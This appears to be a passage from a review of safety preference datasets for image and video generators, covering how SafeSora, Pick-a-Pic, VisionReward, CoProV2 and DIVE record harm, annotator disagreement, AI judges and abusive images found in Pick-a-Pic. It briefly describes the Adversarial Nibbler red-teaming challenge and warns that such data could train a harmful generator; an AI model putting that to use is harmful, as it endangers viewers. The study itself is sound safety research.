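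SafeSora's criteria show why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more sharply when a model can't refuse in words. A black screen follows no instructions, contains no movement and has little visual appeal, so it would rank below almost any other video on helpfulness. A language model's refusal can be more helpful than that if it includes an explanation or a safer suggestion. But when somebody asks a video generator for gore, what fulfils the request is largely what makes the video harmful.

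Some prompts leave room for a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues mention a prompt that asks only for "a war video", which a generator could answer with soldiers waiting in a trench or a street in ruins. Film-makers often keep the worst violence off-screen, and many users would be happy with a video that did the same. This doesn't work if the user mainly wants to see the injury itself.

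Preference pairs like SafeSora's can't teach a generator to refuse, because both videos in a pair are attempts to satisfy the prompt. When one is safer, it is often because the generator failed to produce what the prompt described. Dai and colleagues gave the four open generators 300 prompts written to provoke harmful videos and found that most of the harmless results came from such failures. VideoCrafter1 made fewer harmful videos than VideoCrafter2 mainly because it was worse at following the prompts. Training on harmlessness preferences from such generators may partly reward them for being bad at depicting harmful subjects. As generators improve, there will be fewer of these failures to learn from, and developers who want safe examples will have to produce them deliberately.

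A chatbot that passes requests to a generator can refuse in words before the generator runs. This solves the problem for the company's own users, but the generator itself still cannot refuse.

### What other datasets record

SafeSora's separate harmlessness preference is unusual. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) has only one choice per pair of images. Users of a public web app wrote their own prompts, then picked one of two images or declared a tie. The researchers dealt with harm by blocking certain phrases and banning some users, and they acknowledge that explicit images remain in the data.

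In Pick-a-Pic, the person who asked for the image also judges it. This helps with measuring helpfulness, because other people are poor at guessing what a user had in mind. When friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to predict users' choices, they scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. But it makes harm harder to measure, because someone who wanted a violent picture will presumably prefer the image that shows violence, and the dataset includes nobody else's opinion.

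The largest collections also concentrate on quality. HPDv2, the second version of the Human Preference Dataset, contains about 798,000 choices over 434,000 pairs of images, according to *FestDPO* (2026). *HPSv3* (2025) describes its successor, HPDv3, which has 1.17 million comparisons, more than twenty times as many as SafeSora. Annotators chose between images based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and harm was not a criterion.

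ImageReward separates helpfulness from harmlessness in its annotations but not in its reward model. Annotators ticked boxes for sexual content, violence, psychological discomfort and the defamation of protected groups, and rated prompt match, fidelity and overall quality from 1 to 7. The reward model was trained only on the overall ranking, so harm could affect it only through the guide's instruction to rank toxic images lower. That can't have happened often, because annotators found distorted bodies in 21.14% of the images, repeated figures or objects in 3.16%, and harmful content in even fewer.

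Two later datasets record harm in more detail. For *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate images and videos one at a time on scales, then converted the scales into yes-or-no questions. Four of the image questions concern safety, ranging from whether the image is completely safe to whether it avoids serious harm. Unlike a preference between two images, the answers show whether an image is acceptable on its own.

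The researchers then looked for the weights that best predict people's overall preferences. The final score R is the sum of the weights w for every question i with the answer "yes":

$$R = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{yes}]$$

The question of whether an image matches its prompt has a weight of 2.354. The four safety questions have weights of 0, 0, 0.012 and 0.015. An image that fails all four safety questions loses 0.027 points, while one that doesn't match its prompt at all loses 2.354. A seriously harmful image that fits its prompt will therefore score much higher than a harmless one that doesn't, if they are otherwise alike.

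For video, all four safety questions have a weight of exactly zero. Safety had no measurable correlation with preference in the video data, as one would expect if hardly any of the videos were harmful, so the zeros probably don't mean that people are indifferent to harm. For images, people leaned slightly towards the safer ones, with correlations of about 0.1. To avoid improving one quality at the expense of another, the researchers train generators only on pairs in which the winner scores at least as high as the loser in every dimension. But because the weights are zero, every video scores zero for safety whatever the annotators or the model answered, so this rule can never reject a video pair because the winner is more harmful.

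MJ-Bench-Video is closest to SafeSora, from which it takes 1,496 of its 5,421 pairs. In *MJ-VIDEO*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for a separate preference on each of five aspects: prompt alignment, safety, fineness of detail, coherence, and bias and fairness. Annotators then gave an overall preference. They could answer "same" for any aspect, so they didn't have to choose one video as safer when both were safe.

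Tong and colleagues tested how well existing AI models could identify the safer video in MJ-Bench-Video's test pairs. Many of the scores are simple fractions such as 16.67%, 20%, 25% and 40%, which suggests that only a handful of the pairs had a clearly safer video.

FIRM-Video-90K, the newest dataset of the group, has no measure of harm. To build it, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *FIRM-Video*) used AI models to score 29,348 videos on instruction following, world coherence and perceptual quality. People scored only a separate test set of 250 videos.

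| Dataset | Size | What annotators or models judge | Is harm recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 851,293 image pairs in version 2 | One choice or a tie | No |
| HPDv2 (2023) | About 798,000 choices between images | One choice | No |
| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 image pairs | One ranking, plus ratings of prompt match, fidelity and overall quality | Yes, with checkboxes, but the reward model learns from the ranking |
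| SafeSora (2024) | 51,691 video pairs | Helpfulness and its four parts | Yes, with 12 tags and a separate preference |
| VisionReward (2024) | 81,000 images and videos | Up to 64 yes-or-no questions | Yes, in absolute terms, but with almost no weight in the final score |
| MJ-Bench-Video (2025) | 5,421 video pairs | Five aspects and an overall preference | Yes, with ratings and a separate preference |
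| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17 million comparisons of images | One choice, based on aesthetics, prompt match and coherence | No |
| FIRM-Video-90K (2026) | 88,044 scores for 29,348 videos | Instruction following, world coherence and perceptual quality | No |

The three qualities in FIRM-Video-90K are close to SafeSora's instruction following, correctness and aesthetics. *VideoScore2* (2025) uses much the same three: text alignment, physical consistency and visual quality. It tests its scoring model on only the three corresponding aspects of MJ-Bench-Video, leaving out safety and bias. This is fair, because the model was never meant to judge harm, but it means that even a dataset with safety labels can end up being used to test only quality.

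A score that leaves out harm can still be higher for harmful videos. Zhang and colleagues measure instruction following by breaking the prompt into requirements, rating each one's importance from 1 to 5, and calculating the weighted share that the video satisfies. Suppose the astronaut prompt became four requirements: dead astronauts (importance 5), blood (4), a setting in space (4) and a cinematic look (2). A video that shows everything scores 15 out of 15, while a restrained shot of an empty spacecraft satisfies only the last two requirements and scores 6. Training a generator on this score alone would push it towards showing the bodies and the blood.

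### Honesty and bias

SafeSora's decision to drop honesty is defensible. A language model's answer usually contains claims that can be true or false, but a video of a dragon doesn't. Kirstain and colleagues argue that people mainly use image generators to make fiction. As with the picture of the ballot drop box, whether a realistic clip deceives anyone depends on how someone later presents it.

The criteria closest to honesty in these datasets can reward deception. SafeSora's correctness and ImageReward's fidelity both concern whether things look as they should. Under ImageReward's guide, for example, Spider-Man should have only two legs, a rule that has little to do with truth. A fake news clip with realistic bodies and movement would score higher on correctness than a clumsy one, and would also fool more people. Unless deception counts against a video under harmlessness, every part of SafeSora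 that bears on deception favours the more convincing fake. A tag for misleading material would be more practical than a third overall preference for honesty, because annotators could apply it when the prompt clearly asks for fake evidence and leave it off fantasy subjects such as dragons.

Bias is harder to add. MJ-Bench-Video covers it, but annotators still judge one pair at a time, which can catch only individual demeaning outputs. SafeSora's guide, for example, describes a prompt for a neighbourhood where Black people live. The generator produced a very run-down one, and the guide treats the video as possible racial discrimination. But a tendency to make such neighbourhoods run-down, or to add headscarves, shows up only across many outputs. To judge it, an annotator would need to compare two sets of outputs for the same prompt, perhaps twenty from each version of a generator. None of the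 eight datasets in the table is built for this comparison.

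## Gathering prompts and outputs to compare

Dataset builders have to decide where to get prompts and which generators will produce the outputs that annotators judge.

### SafeSora's prompts and videos

Dai and colleagues took 6,552 of SafeSora's 14,711 prompts from real requests for videos. Of these, 5,203 came from four video-generation channels on Discord, a chat service, and 1,349 were harmful prompts selected from VidProM, an earlier collection of Discord users' video prompts. To balance the categories better, researchers wrote the remaining 8,159, either by adapting text from image datasets or by inventing prompts on particular themes.

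The team then used GPT-4, a language model, to discard some meaningless prompts and pick out the safety-critical ones, which make up 48.61% of the total, or about 7,150. That share reflects how the team selected and wrote the prompts, so it doesn't measure how often users ask for harmful videos. A random sample of requests would probably have contained far fewer safety-critical prompts, and annotators would have spent most of their time on harmless ones.

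SafeSora has about four videos per prompt on average, and 28.39% of prompts have at least five. OpenAI's video generator Sora inspired the project, but the dataset contains no Sora videos. The paper's abstract mentions four generators, while its main text names five: the commercial services Pika, FullJourney and Mootion, and the open models VideoCrafter2 and Hotshot-XL. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't list the generator among the contents of each record, so a researcher may struggle to separate the weaker generators' videos from the rest.

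Some of the clips are very short. Hotshot-XL made 8 frames per video and VideoCrafter2 made 16. That is enough to show a wound, but a harm that depends on how events unfold, such as a staged confession, would be difficult to fit in.

Many real prompts were too vague to produce a good video, so a language model enriched the user's prompt for 42.30% of the videos. Four of the paper's eight full examples, including the dead astronauts example, compare a video made from the original prompt with one made from the enriched prompt. Annotators found the enriched version more helpful in two of the four and the original more helpful in the other two.

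Rewriting can also change how harmful the request is. One user asked for an evil baby in a bathtub full of blood. The first rewritten prompt added blood splattering on the walls, and the second replaced the blood with a red liquid like cranberry juice. Annotators judged both videos harmful, but found the first more helpful and the second safer. Researchers can use rewrites like the second to get milder videos without relying on the generator to fail.

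### Users and volunteers as sources

Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic's users through social media and had them sign in with a Gmail or Discord account. Each time a user chooses between two images, the app replaces the rejected one with a new image, until the user changes the prompt. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts.

The researchers first tried showing some users four images at once and others two images with no option to declare a tie. Showing two images and allowing ties kept users most interested and produced the most agreement between raters.

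This method costs little because people want the pictures and judge them along the way. But a favourite image stays on the screen, so users can choose it over a long series of new ones, and it then appears in many pairs. The paper's training set averages nearly 16 examples per prompt and 133 per user. Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to examples from frequently repeated prompts when they trained their scoring model. They also limited users to 1,000 interactions, though they periodically raised this limit.

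In Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that began in 2023, volunteers look for prompts that seem harmless but lead an image generator to make something unsafe. They submit the examples they find, and other people later rate them. This is a good way to find problems that a list of banned words would miss. But volunteers don't submit the many ordinary prompts that worked properly, so the collection can't show how common the failures are.

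### How CoProV2 makes its pairs

In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the CoProV2 dataset without users or annotators. They started with 723 concepts (words or short phrases) in seven categories of harm, and told a language model to write offensive captions of up to 15 words, each containing one concept. A language model then rewrote each caption to remove the harmful content, and an image generator made one picture from each version. In the dataset, the picture made from the safe caption is the preferred response to the harmful caption.

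Suppose the concept is "fight". The harmful caption might be "Two men fight in a car park and one has a bloody nose", and the safe version "Two men chat in a car park and one has a big smile". The dataset would record the picture of the men chatting as the better response to the harmful caption. If both pictures show two men in a car park, the main difference between them is the violence, so training should change that and not the rest of the picture.

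The result is 23,690 pairs, or about 33 for each concept. Liu and colleagues used 15,690 for training and kept 8,000 for testing.

The researchers assumed that a similar safe image is always the better response to a harmful prompt, so no human judged these pairs. This spares annotators from looking at thousands of unpleasant pictures, and developers can repeat the process with the generator they want to train. In Pick-a-Pic and SafeSora, by contrast, the outputs come from a fixed set of generators that are now old.

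Without human checks, though, some pairs will be wrong. The safe caption is supposed to stay close to the harmful one, but the language model is told to write a "very positive" sentence, which can be the opposite of the original. The fight in the car park could become two friends hugging on a beach. Training on that pair would make the generator less likely to depict car parks as well as violence.

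The picture generated from a harmful caption may not be harmful either. Automatic classifiers flagged 43% of the pictures from the harmful captions as unsafe in one of the paper's comparisons and 51% in another. Some of the remaining pictures were probably harmful in ways the classifiers missed, but in others the generator must have left out the harm. If the "unsafe" picture only shows two men standing near a car, a preference for the picture of them chatting provides very little information about violence.

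The list of concepts also contains ordinary words, such as "knife" and "leftist". The language model was instructed to choose an offensive meaning when a word had several meanings, and in one caption it portrayed leftists as murderers. Removing the leftists along with the murder might teach a generator to avoid a political group instead of violence. An annotator could have noticed this, but the automatic process has no step for catching it.

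### What each source misses

The same classifiers help show how much the wording of prompts matters. Liu and colleagues compared CoProV2 with four other sets of prompts: its predecessor CoPro, the I2P and Unsafe Diffusion test sets, and ordinary photo captions from the COCO collection. The last column gives the inappropriate probability, the share of the resulting images that the classifiers flagged as unsafe.

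| Prompt set | Who wrote it | Number of prompts | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | People describing ordinary photographs | 3,000 | 6% |
| CoPro | A language model | 56,526 | 23% |
| I2P | People | 4,703 | 36% |
| CoProV2 | A language model told to be offensive | 23,690 | 43% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | People | 932 | 47% |

CoPro has more than twice as many prompts as CoProV2, but its prompts were only about half as likely to produce a flagged image. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how many harmful examples a dataset will contain. The share of prompts that produce flagged images isn't a complete measure of quality either, because a set of crude, explicit captions could score highly and still look nothing like the requests that cause trouble in practice. Liu and colleagues use I2P and Unsafe Diffusion to test whether their training works on prompts that differ from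 CoProV2's in format and content.

SafeSora's researcher-written prompts have a similar limitation. They can fill gaps in the harm categories, but they depend on what the researchers thought of. For instance, SafeSora's list of harms gave them little reason to write prompts like those Grok's users later wrote. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict how people will misuse video generators and say the set of prompts should grow over time.

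Prompts from real users reduce this problem but don't remove it. People may ask for different things in a Discord channel, where others can watch, than in private. Pick-a-Pic's bans on users who made explicit images were sensible for a public app, but they left the dataset with fewer examples of the behaviour a harmlessness dataset needs to cover.

The choice of generator can hide harm too, since weak generators like those in SafeSora's tests often look safe only because they can't follow harmful prompts.

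Better generators don't always make more harmful images. Liu and colleagues gave the same I2P prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion XL, and classifiers flagged 36% of the older model's images and 31% of the newer model's. On CoProV2's test prompts, the rates were 51% and 49%. The newer model may have had cleaner training data, or its images may have been harder for the classifiers to judge. Either way, dataset builders can't predict how harmful a generator will be from how capable it is, so they need to collect new outputs when the generators change.

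### Illegal images in Pick-a-Pic

Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, they drew ten random samples of 1,000 examples from the dataset's first version. They kept the image the user had preferred in each example and ran a program that lists the objects and people it detects. Then they checked which items tended to appear together. The combination of "girl" with words for nudity and underwear led them to the abusive images. They also found pornography and many sexualised images of women.

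Some prompts requested abusive or explicit material, but others contained nothing sexual. One gave only a woman's nationality and hair colour, and the generator depicted her naked. The dataset's list of banned phrases couldn't catch explicit images made from innocent prompts, and it evidently missed some explicit prompts too.

Abdel Magid and colleagues say that users chose these images, but that doesn't always mean they wanted them. If the app showed someone two explicit images that they hadn't asked for, they had to pick one, declare a tie or change the prompt to continue. The researchers also picked an image at random when a user declared a tie. The user's motive makes no difference for training, however, because the dataset lists the chosen image as preferred.

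The paper doesn't report how many of the images were abusive. The ten samples covered at most 10,000 of the 583,747 training examples that Kirstain and colleagues describe, or less than 2%, so the rest of the dataset probably contained more abusive images.

Abdel Magid and colleagues sent the identifiers of the flagged examples to the dataset's creators, who promptly took it offline. But researchers have kept using the data. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) used Pick-a-Pic's second version for training so that its results would be comparable with those of earlier methods. For its user study, it took prompts from HPDv2 instead, to protect participants from the explicit prompts in Pick-a-Pic. *FestDPO* (2026) also used the second version, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the recorded choices of 631 people from the first.

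These researchers may have had copies from before the takedown, or a later release with some of the material removed. Taking a dataset offline doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Once a dataset becomes the standard for comparing methods, researchers have a reason to keep using it even when they know about its problems.

### Screening, consent and access

The Pick-a-Pic case shows that builders need to screen images as well as prompts. The organisation LAION (2024) screened LAION-5B, its huge collection of links to captioned web images, after researchers at Stanford University reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it. LAION compared the collection with lists of known links and image fingerprints from child-protection groups, removed 2,236 links and released the cleaned version as Re-LAION-5B.

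The same method would be much less effective for a preference dataset, because a fingerprint list can only identify images someone has already found, and a generator makes new ones. Builders would also need a classifier for unfamiliar images, like the one OpenAI now shares, and trained staff to check what it flags. The screening has to happen before annotators see the images, not just before release. In an app like Pick-a-Pic, where users see each image as soon as it is generated, the classifier would have to run inside the app.

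Consent is another weak point. Pick-a-Pic's users explicitly agreed to let the researchers publish their prompts and choices, and the researchers replaced users' names with anonymous identifiers. For SafeSora, Dai and colleagues say they scraped Discord legally and refer to its terms of service. Even if those terms permit scraping, they are a weaker form of consent than asking the people who wrote the prompts.

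Neither approach gets consent from people who appear in the prompts or images but didn't write the prompts. One of the sexual prompts printed in the SafeSora paper includes what looks like a real performer's name. If an image is illegal to distribute, consent from the user who generated it doesn't make publishing it lawful.

SafeSora's CC BY-NC 4.0 licence lets people share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. Dai and colleagues recommend using it only for research until someone has verified whose values it represents. They warn that "the same data also indicates how to train a harmful assistant". Each pair identifies both the safer and the more harmful video, and the training formula works equally well for favouring either one.

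A licence won't stop someone who intends to misuse the data. Dai and colleagues suggest discussing whether to put the safety-related parts behind a gate, a feature of the hosting site Hugging Face that requires people to request access. Someone could lie on the request form, but the dataset's owners would at least have a record of who had downloaded it. If Pick-a-Pic had been gated, its owners could have asked the people who downloaded it to delete the abusive images.

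Restricting access also makes outside audits harder. Abdel Magid and colleagues had no role in making Pick-a-Pic, and could examine it because it was public. If its creators had shared it only with a few teams that wanted to train generators, the abusive images might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anyone who restricts access to a dataset would also need to let independent auditors in, preferably before everyone else.

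## Collecting judgements and handling disagreement

The judgements in SafeSora come from 28 full-time annotators at AIJet Data, a data-labelling firm. The firm assembled and managed the team, and Dai and colleagues had no direct contact with it. The annotators worked eight-hour days with weekends off and earned an estimated average of $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage of $3.69. Dai and colleagues paid the firm above the market rate to get better-qualified annotators, whose main experience was in labelling text.

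### Thirty decisions for each pair

An annotator judged each pair of videos in two stages, answering narrower questions before making an overall choice. For helpfulness, the annotator made five choices between the videos, one for each of its four parts and one overall. For harmlessness, the annotator answered yes or no to 12 harm tags for each video, making 24 decisions in all, and then chose the safer video.

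A quality-control department then reviewed the results, and the researchers spot-checked 20% of each batch. Spot checks work well for questions that have a right answer. If a video shows a gunshot wound and has no violence tag, the checker can send the annotation back. Overall preferences are harder to check, because the guide tells annotators to use their own judgement. A checker who prefers the other video has no grounds to call the annotator wrong, and if checkers send such answers back anyway, the dataset will partly reflect their views.

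Each SafeSora record holds only one answer to each question, so users of the dataset can't tell a pair on which nearly everyone would agree from one that would divide people evenly.

### What the consistency rule can hide

SafeSora discards pairs in which an annotator tagged only one video as harmful but then called it the safer of the two. This must often remove real mistakes, since someone who tags the first video as gory, finds nothing wrong with the second and then picks the first as safer has probably clicked the wrong button.

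Sometimes, though, the annotator may have given this answer deliberately. The tags cover some mild material, such as a calm street protest, which could fall under "debated sensitive social issue". Suppose one video shows a calm protest and the other shows a child's face that the generator has badly distorted. An annotator might tag the protest, find no tag for the face, and still judge the protest video safer. The rule treats this answer as noise, although it may show that the list of tags is incomplete.

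The rule also catches carelessness only in pairs where exactly one video has a tag. If a tired annotator starts choosing the safer video at random, about half of the choices in those pairs break the rule and the rest pass. When both videos have tags, or neither does, every random choice passes. The cleaned data will therefore look more consistent than the annotators were. It would help to know how many answers broke the rule. If it was 3% of the pairs with one tagged video, and all of those were slips, then annotators probably answered about 6% of such pairs at random, and perhaps a similar share of the rest.

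The tags and the preferences can't be used to confirm each other either, because the researchers have removed the cases in which they conflict.

### DIVE and the problem of disagreement

Another approach is to show fewer outputs to many more people. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), a Google DeepMind dataset of 1,000 prompt-image pairs that 637 annotators judged for harm. The annotators came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each person judged about 50 images. The paper reports 20 to 30 annotators per image, but its 31,980 responses give an average of about 32 per image.

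The annotators scored each image separately on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". They first rated how harmful they found it themselves, then how harmful they thought other people would find it. They could answer "unsure" if the image was unclear or they lacked the cultural background to judge it. They could also explain their answers, and left 5,372 comments.

To catch careless annotators, Rastogi and colleagues mixed in five plainly harmless images, such as a photo of a dog. They also reviewed people who worked unusually fast or gave inconsistent answers. They excluded the worst annotators' answers from the main results but kept them in the public dataset. This is safer than SafeSora's rule because the test images have an obvious answer and other researchers can reverse the exclusions. But choosing "not harmful" very often also triggered a review, so the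 process could flag careful annotators who are hard to offend.

Agreement among the annotators was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers had looked for images that would divide people, so this score isn't proof that people can't agree about harmful images. They took the images from Adversarial Nibbler, the public challenge for finding unsafe images. The volunteer who submitted each image had already judged it unsafe, and five annotators trained in safety policy had also judged it. The researchers gave priority to images on which these six people were evenly split.

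| How many of the six called the image unsafe | Share of Adversarial Nibbler | Share of DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| One (only the volunteer) | 34% | 37% |
| Two to four | 17% | 53% |
| Five or six | 50% | 11% |

This lowers the agreement figure in two ways. People disagree more about borderline images, and the measure is lower when the images are similar to one another. If a set includes both kittens and severed limbs, annotators will mostly put them in the same order, which raises agreement. DIVE has few images at the worst end, so the figure of 0.24 comes from hard cases, and a dataset of ordinary requests would probably score higher.

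Agreement about harm can be modest even without this kind of selection. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers on gender-related subjects. Within groups such as women, conservatives or Black participants, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on the same kind of scale.

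### How much do groups explain?

Rastogi and colleagues found that women tended to give higher scores than men for harm to themselves, with a probability of 0.55. This means that if a woman and a man from the same age band and ethnic group are chosen at random, and each scores an image on the same topic, the woman's score will be higher about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. The probability was 0.57 for Black annotators compared with White annotators, and 0.503, or almost even, for the youngest age band compared with the oldest.

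When people estimated how others would feel, the gaps narrowed to 0.52 between women and men and 0.53 between Black and White annotators. People seem to partly know when their own reaction is unusual. If a questionnaire asks whether an image is harmful without saying to whom, the answers will mix annotators' own reactions with their estimates of other people's.

You can infer very little about any one person from a probability of 0.57, but small differences can still change decisions about borderline images. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black annotators gave an average of 1.2 for harm to themselves, and White annotators gave 0.77. Rastogi and colleagues simulated the panels of five that many companies use. They repeatedly drew five responses from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that only one of the panels would flag. Of the 450 images about bias, panels of Black, Latinx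 or South Asian annotators would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that a panel of everyone else would have passed. In every category, panels of women flagged between 9 and 14 images that panels of men did not.

Annotators in narrower groups sometimes agreed with one another more. Young Black annotators agreed with one another at 0.33 and with everyone else at 0.24. Older Latinx annotators, however, agreed with one another less than they agreed with outsiders. Even 0.33 is low, so a developer who asks one person to speak for a group will mostly learn that person's own views.

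DIVE also leaves out most of the world, since all its annotators lived in the United States or Britain. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both annotators' demographics and where they came from, and found only eight. They sorted the annotators into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, the zone helped predict people's ratings even after they accounted for demographics such as age and gender. They estimate that annotators chosen without regard to culture would label about 10% of the items "safe" even though people from at least one cultural background would consider them unsafe.

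This is a good reason to worry about SafeSora, whose 28 annotators all worked for one firm. But the same analysis shows the limits of recruiting by group. Age, gender and ethnicity accounted for about 5% of the lasting differences between individual annotators, and cultural zone also accounted for about 5%. The rest comes from things that recruitment forms don't record, such as experience, temperament and moral beliefs.

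### Ordinary annotators and trained ones

Companies often give safety questions to annotators trained on the company's policy. Rastogi and colleagues could compare such annotators with people who lacked that training, because five policy-trained annotators had already judged every image in DIVE. A majority of the five had called 24% of the images unsafe.

Rastogi and colleagues took the most common score that DIVE's annotators gave each image and counted how often trained annotators had passed images that DIVE's annotators found harmful. The trained annotators missed relatively few sexual or violent images, but they and two automatic safety classifiers missed many biased ones. The researchers suggest that recognising bias takes more knowledge of particular cultures. A policy can define nudity fairly precisely, but it's harder to write down why a picture of "typical scientists" might insult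 someone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained annotators. Judging by the figures for Adversarial Nibbler, they had flagged about 53% of that collection. DIVE dropped most of the images that they all considered unsafe, so it contains few of their successes and many of their doubtful cases. Rastogi and colleagues also used the higher of each person's two scores, so an image could count as harmful because people who didn't mind it guessed that others would. They had no information about the five trained annotators' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the policy or those backgrounds explained the difference.

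The finding about bias is still useful because the gap was much larger for biased images than for sexual images from the same selection. A developer with a limited budget could use trained annotators for nudity and gore, and save the larger, more varied panels for stereotypes and insults.

### One label, several labels or all the answers

When several people judge the same image, someone has to decide what to record. Suppose ten annotators see a cartoon of a religious festival. Three of the four who belong to the religion find the cartoon harmful, as does one of the other six, for a total of four out of ten.

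| What the dataset keeps | The record for the cartoon |
|---|---|
| One majority label | Not harmful |
| A label for each group | Harmful to members of the religion, not harmful to others |
| The full distribution | 40% harmful, 60% not harmful |

Taking the majority label is simple, but it discards information about how raters disagreed. A generator trained on it would treat the disputed cartoon like a picture of a teapot. Majority voting is a sensible way to correct slips, because if nine people see a wound and one doesn't, the tenth probably missed it. It handles differences in values poorly, since a minority can lose every vote about material that mainly concerns them.

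Group labels keep the pattern, but each one is based on fewer people's answers. If the four members of the religion had answered by tossing coins, at least three would have said "harmful" 31% of the time. Researchers also have to guess in advance which groups matter. DIVE recorded age, gender and ethnicity, so its data couldn't be used to produce a label for members of a religion. Someone still has to decide which group's label the generator should follow when the viewer is unknown.

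The full distribution of judgements shows how divided people were and lets each developer set a threshold. One developer might avoid anything that more than 30% of people find harmful, while another might allow anything below 50%. The distribution alone doesn't show whether the objections came mostly from one group.

The best record is therefore the ten separate answers, along with any personal details the annotators agreed to share. Researchers can work out the other three versions from these, but can't recover the separate answers from a majority label. However, with ten annotators per pair instead of one, SafeSora's budget would have covered about 5,000 pairs instead of 51,691. A compromise would be to collect one or two answers for most pairs and ten for those that look contentious.

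The choice also affects what a reward model or cost model learns. If six of ten annotators call video A safer than video B, and training uses all ten answers, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If training uses only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the model learns to be far too confident about a close call. With only one annotator, there is a 40% chance that the dataset records B as safer.

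Ali and colleagues tested several of these options by training seven language models on different versions of their ratings, including one with every rating, one with majority votes and one with only the unanimous cases. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of this difference could come from the amount of training data, because participants gave about three ratings for each answer and a majority vote combines them into one training example. The same figure may not hold for images, but the result suggests that disagreement can contain information worth keeping for training.

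### AI models as annotators

Human annotators are slow, expensive and inconsistent, so researchers have tried to replace them with models. In 2024, Dai and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on SafeSora. It couldn't take video as input, so they gave it up to ten of the frames that differed most from the ones before, along with the relevant part of the annotators' guide. GPT-4o agreed closely with the annotators on harm tags, but agreement on preferences was low and moved towards 50%, the level of chance, as the researchers added more frames. Agreement was among the lowest on questions that depend on movement.

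Dai and colleagues point out that one frame is usually enough to spot a harm. That is probably true, but the result for tags also looks better because 76% of SafeSora's videos have no tag, and a judge that never noticed any harm would agree with the annotators about all of those. The failure on preferences is more convincing. It can't all be due to careless annotators, because models trained on SafeSora's preferences predict them noticeably better than chance.

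The result in *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers trained a model to judge videos by starting with a few frames and requesting more when it couldn't decide. Because images take up so much of its memory, the model replaces the frames it has seen with short notes. On three human preference datasets, it picked the video people preferred 76% to 82% of the time, excluding ties. Its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on the longest videos. It did clearly worse when given random extra frames instead of the ones it requested, so its choice of frames matters.

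VR-Thinker had a big advantage over GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues trained it on more than 190,000 human preferences, some from the same collections as the test videos, whereas GPT-4o received only instructions. VR-Thinker could stand in for annotators only after people had been paid to label its training data.

General-purpose models that had no such training were less accurate. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite with human experts, who scored 250 videos from 1 to 5. The models matched the experts' score exactly 30% to 35% of the time and came within one point 69% to 73% of the time. If the experts had used the five scores equally often, always answering "3" would have matched exactly 20% of the time and come within one point 60% of the time. Agreement varied widely between questions. GPT-5 matched the experts exactly on 50% of the videos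 for instruction following, but on only 20% for whether the scene obeyed physics and common sense.

These tests entirely or mostly measure quality, so they don't show that a newer judge could choose the less harmful of two videos. Some researchers rely on AI judges for harm anyway. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 53,101 questions about images, for training models that interpret images. AI models did the labelling that people did for SafeSora. Three models vote on whether each question is safe. In another stage, a large model compares answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

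Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong in about 3% of cases. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong in 10%. Shared blind spots are a real risk when judging harm. In DIVE, the two automatic classifiers and the policy-trained annotators all passed 307 of the 450 images about bias, the category in which each of them missed the most. Wu and colleagues also used one of their three voting models to test how safe the trained models were. If that model overlooks some kind of harm, the mistake could affect both the training data and the test, and the results would still look good.

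A more ambitious idea is to have an AI model answer as different kinds of people would. Rastogi and colleagues prompted Gemma, a small open model from Google, to take the perspective of someone of a given gender, age and ethnicity, and compared its scores with those of DIVE's annotators. The correlation was 0.23, up from 0.024 when the prompt mentioned no group. Much of the gain could come from explaining the scale, because the prompt with a group defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the prompt without one only asked for a number from 0 to 4. The correlation was also about the same for every group, between 0.22 and 0.25, which gives little reason to think that Gemma's scores reflected differences between the groups.

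Saakyan and colleagues likewise found that current language models do not reliably reproduce the judgements of people from different cultures, even with special training. But specially trained models could identify items on which those people would disagree. Finding the contentious items in a large collection is probably the best use for AI models here at the moment, because the expensive panels of ten or thirty people then don't spend time on uncontroversial ones.

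### Protecting annotators

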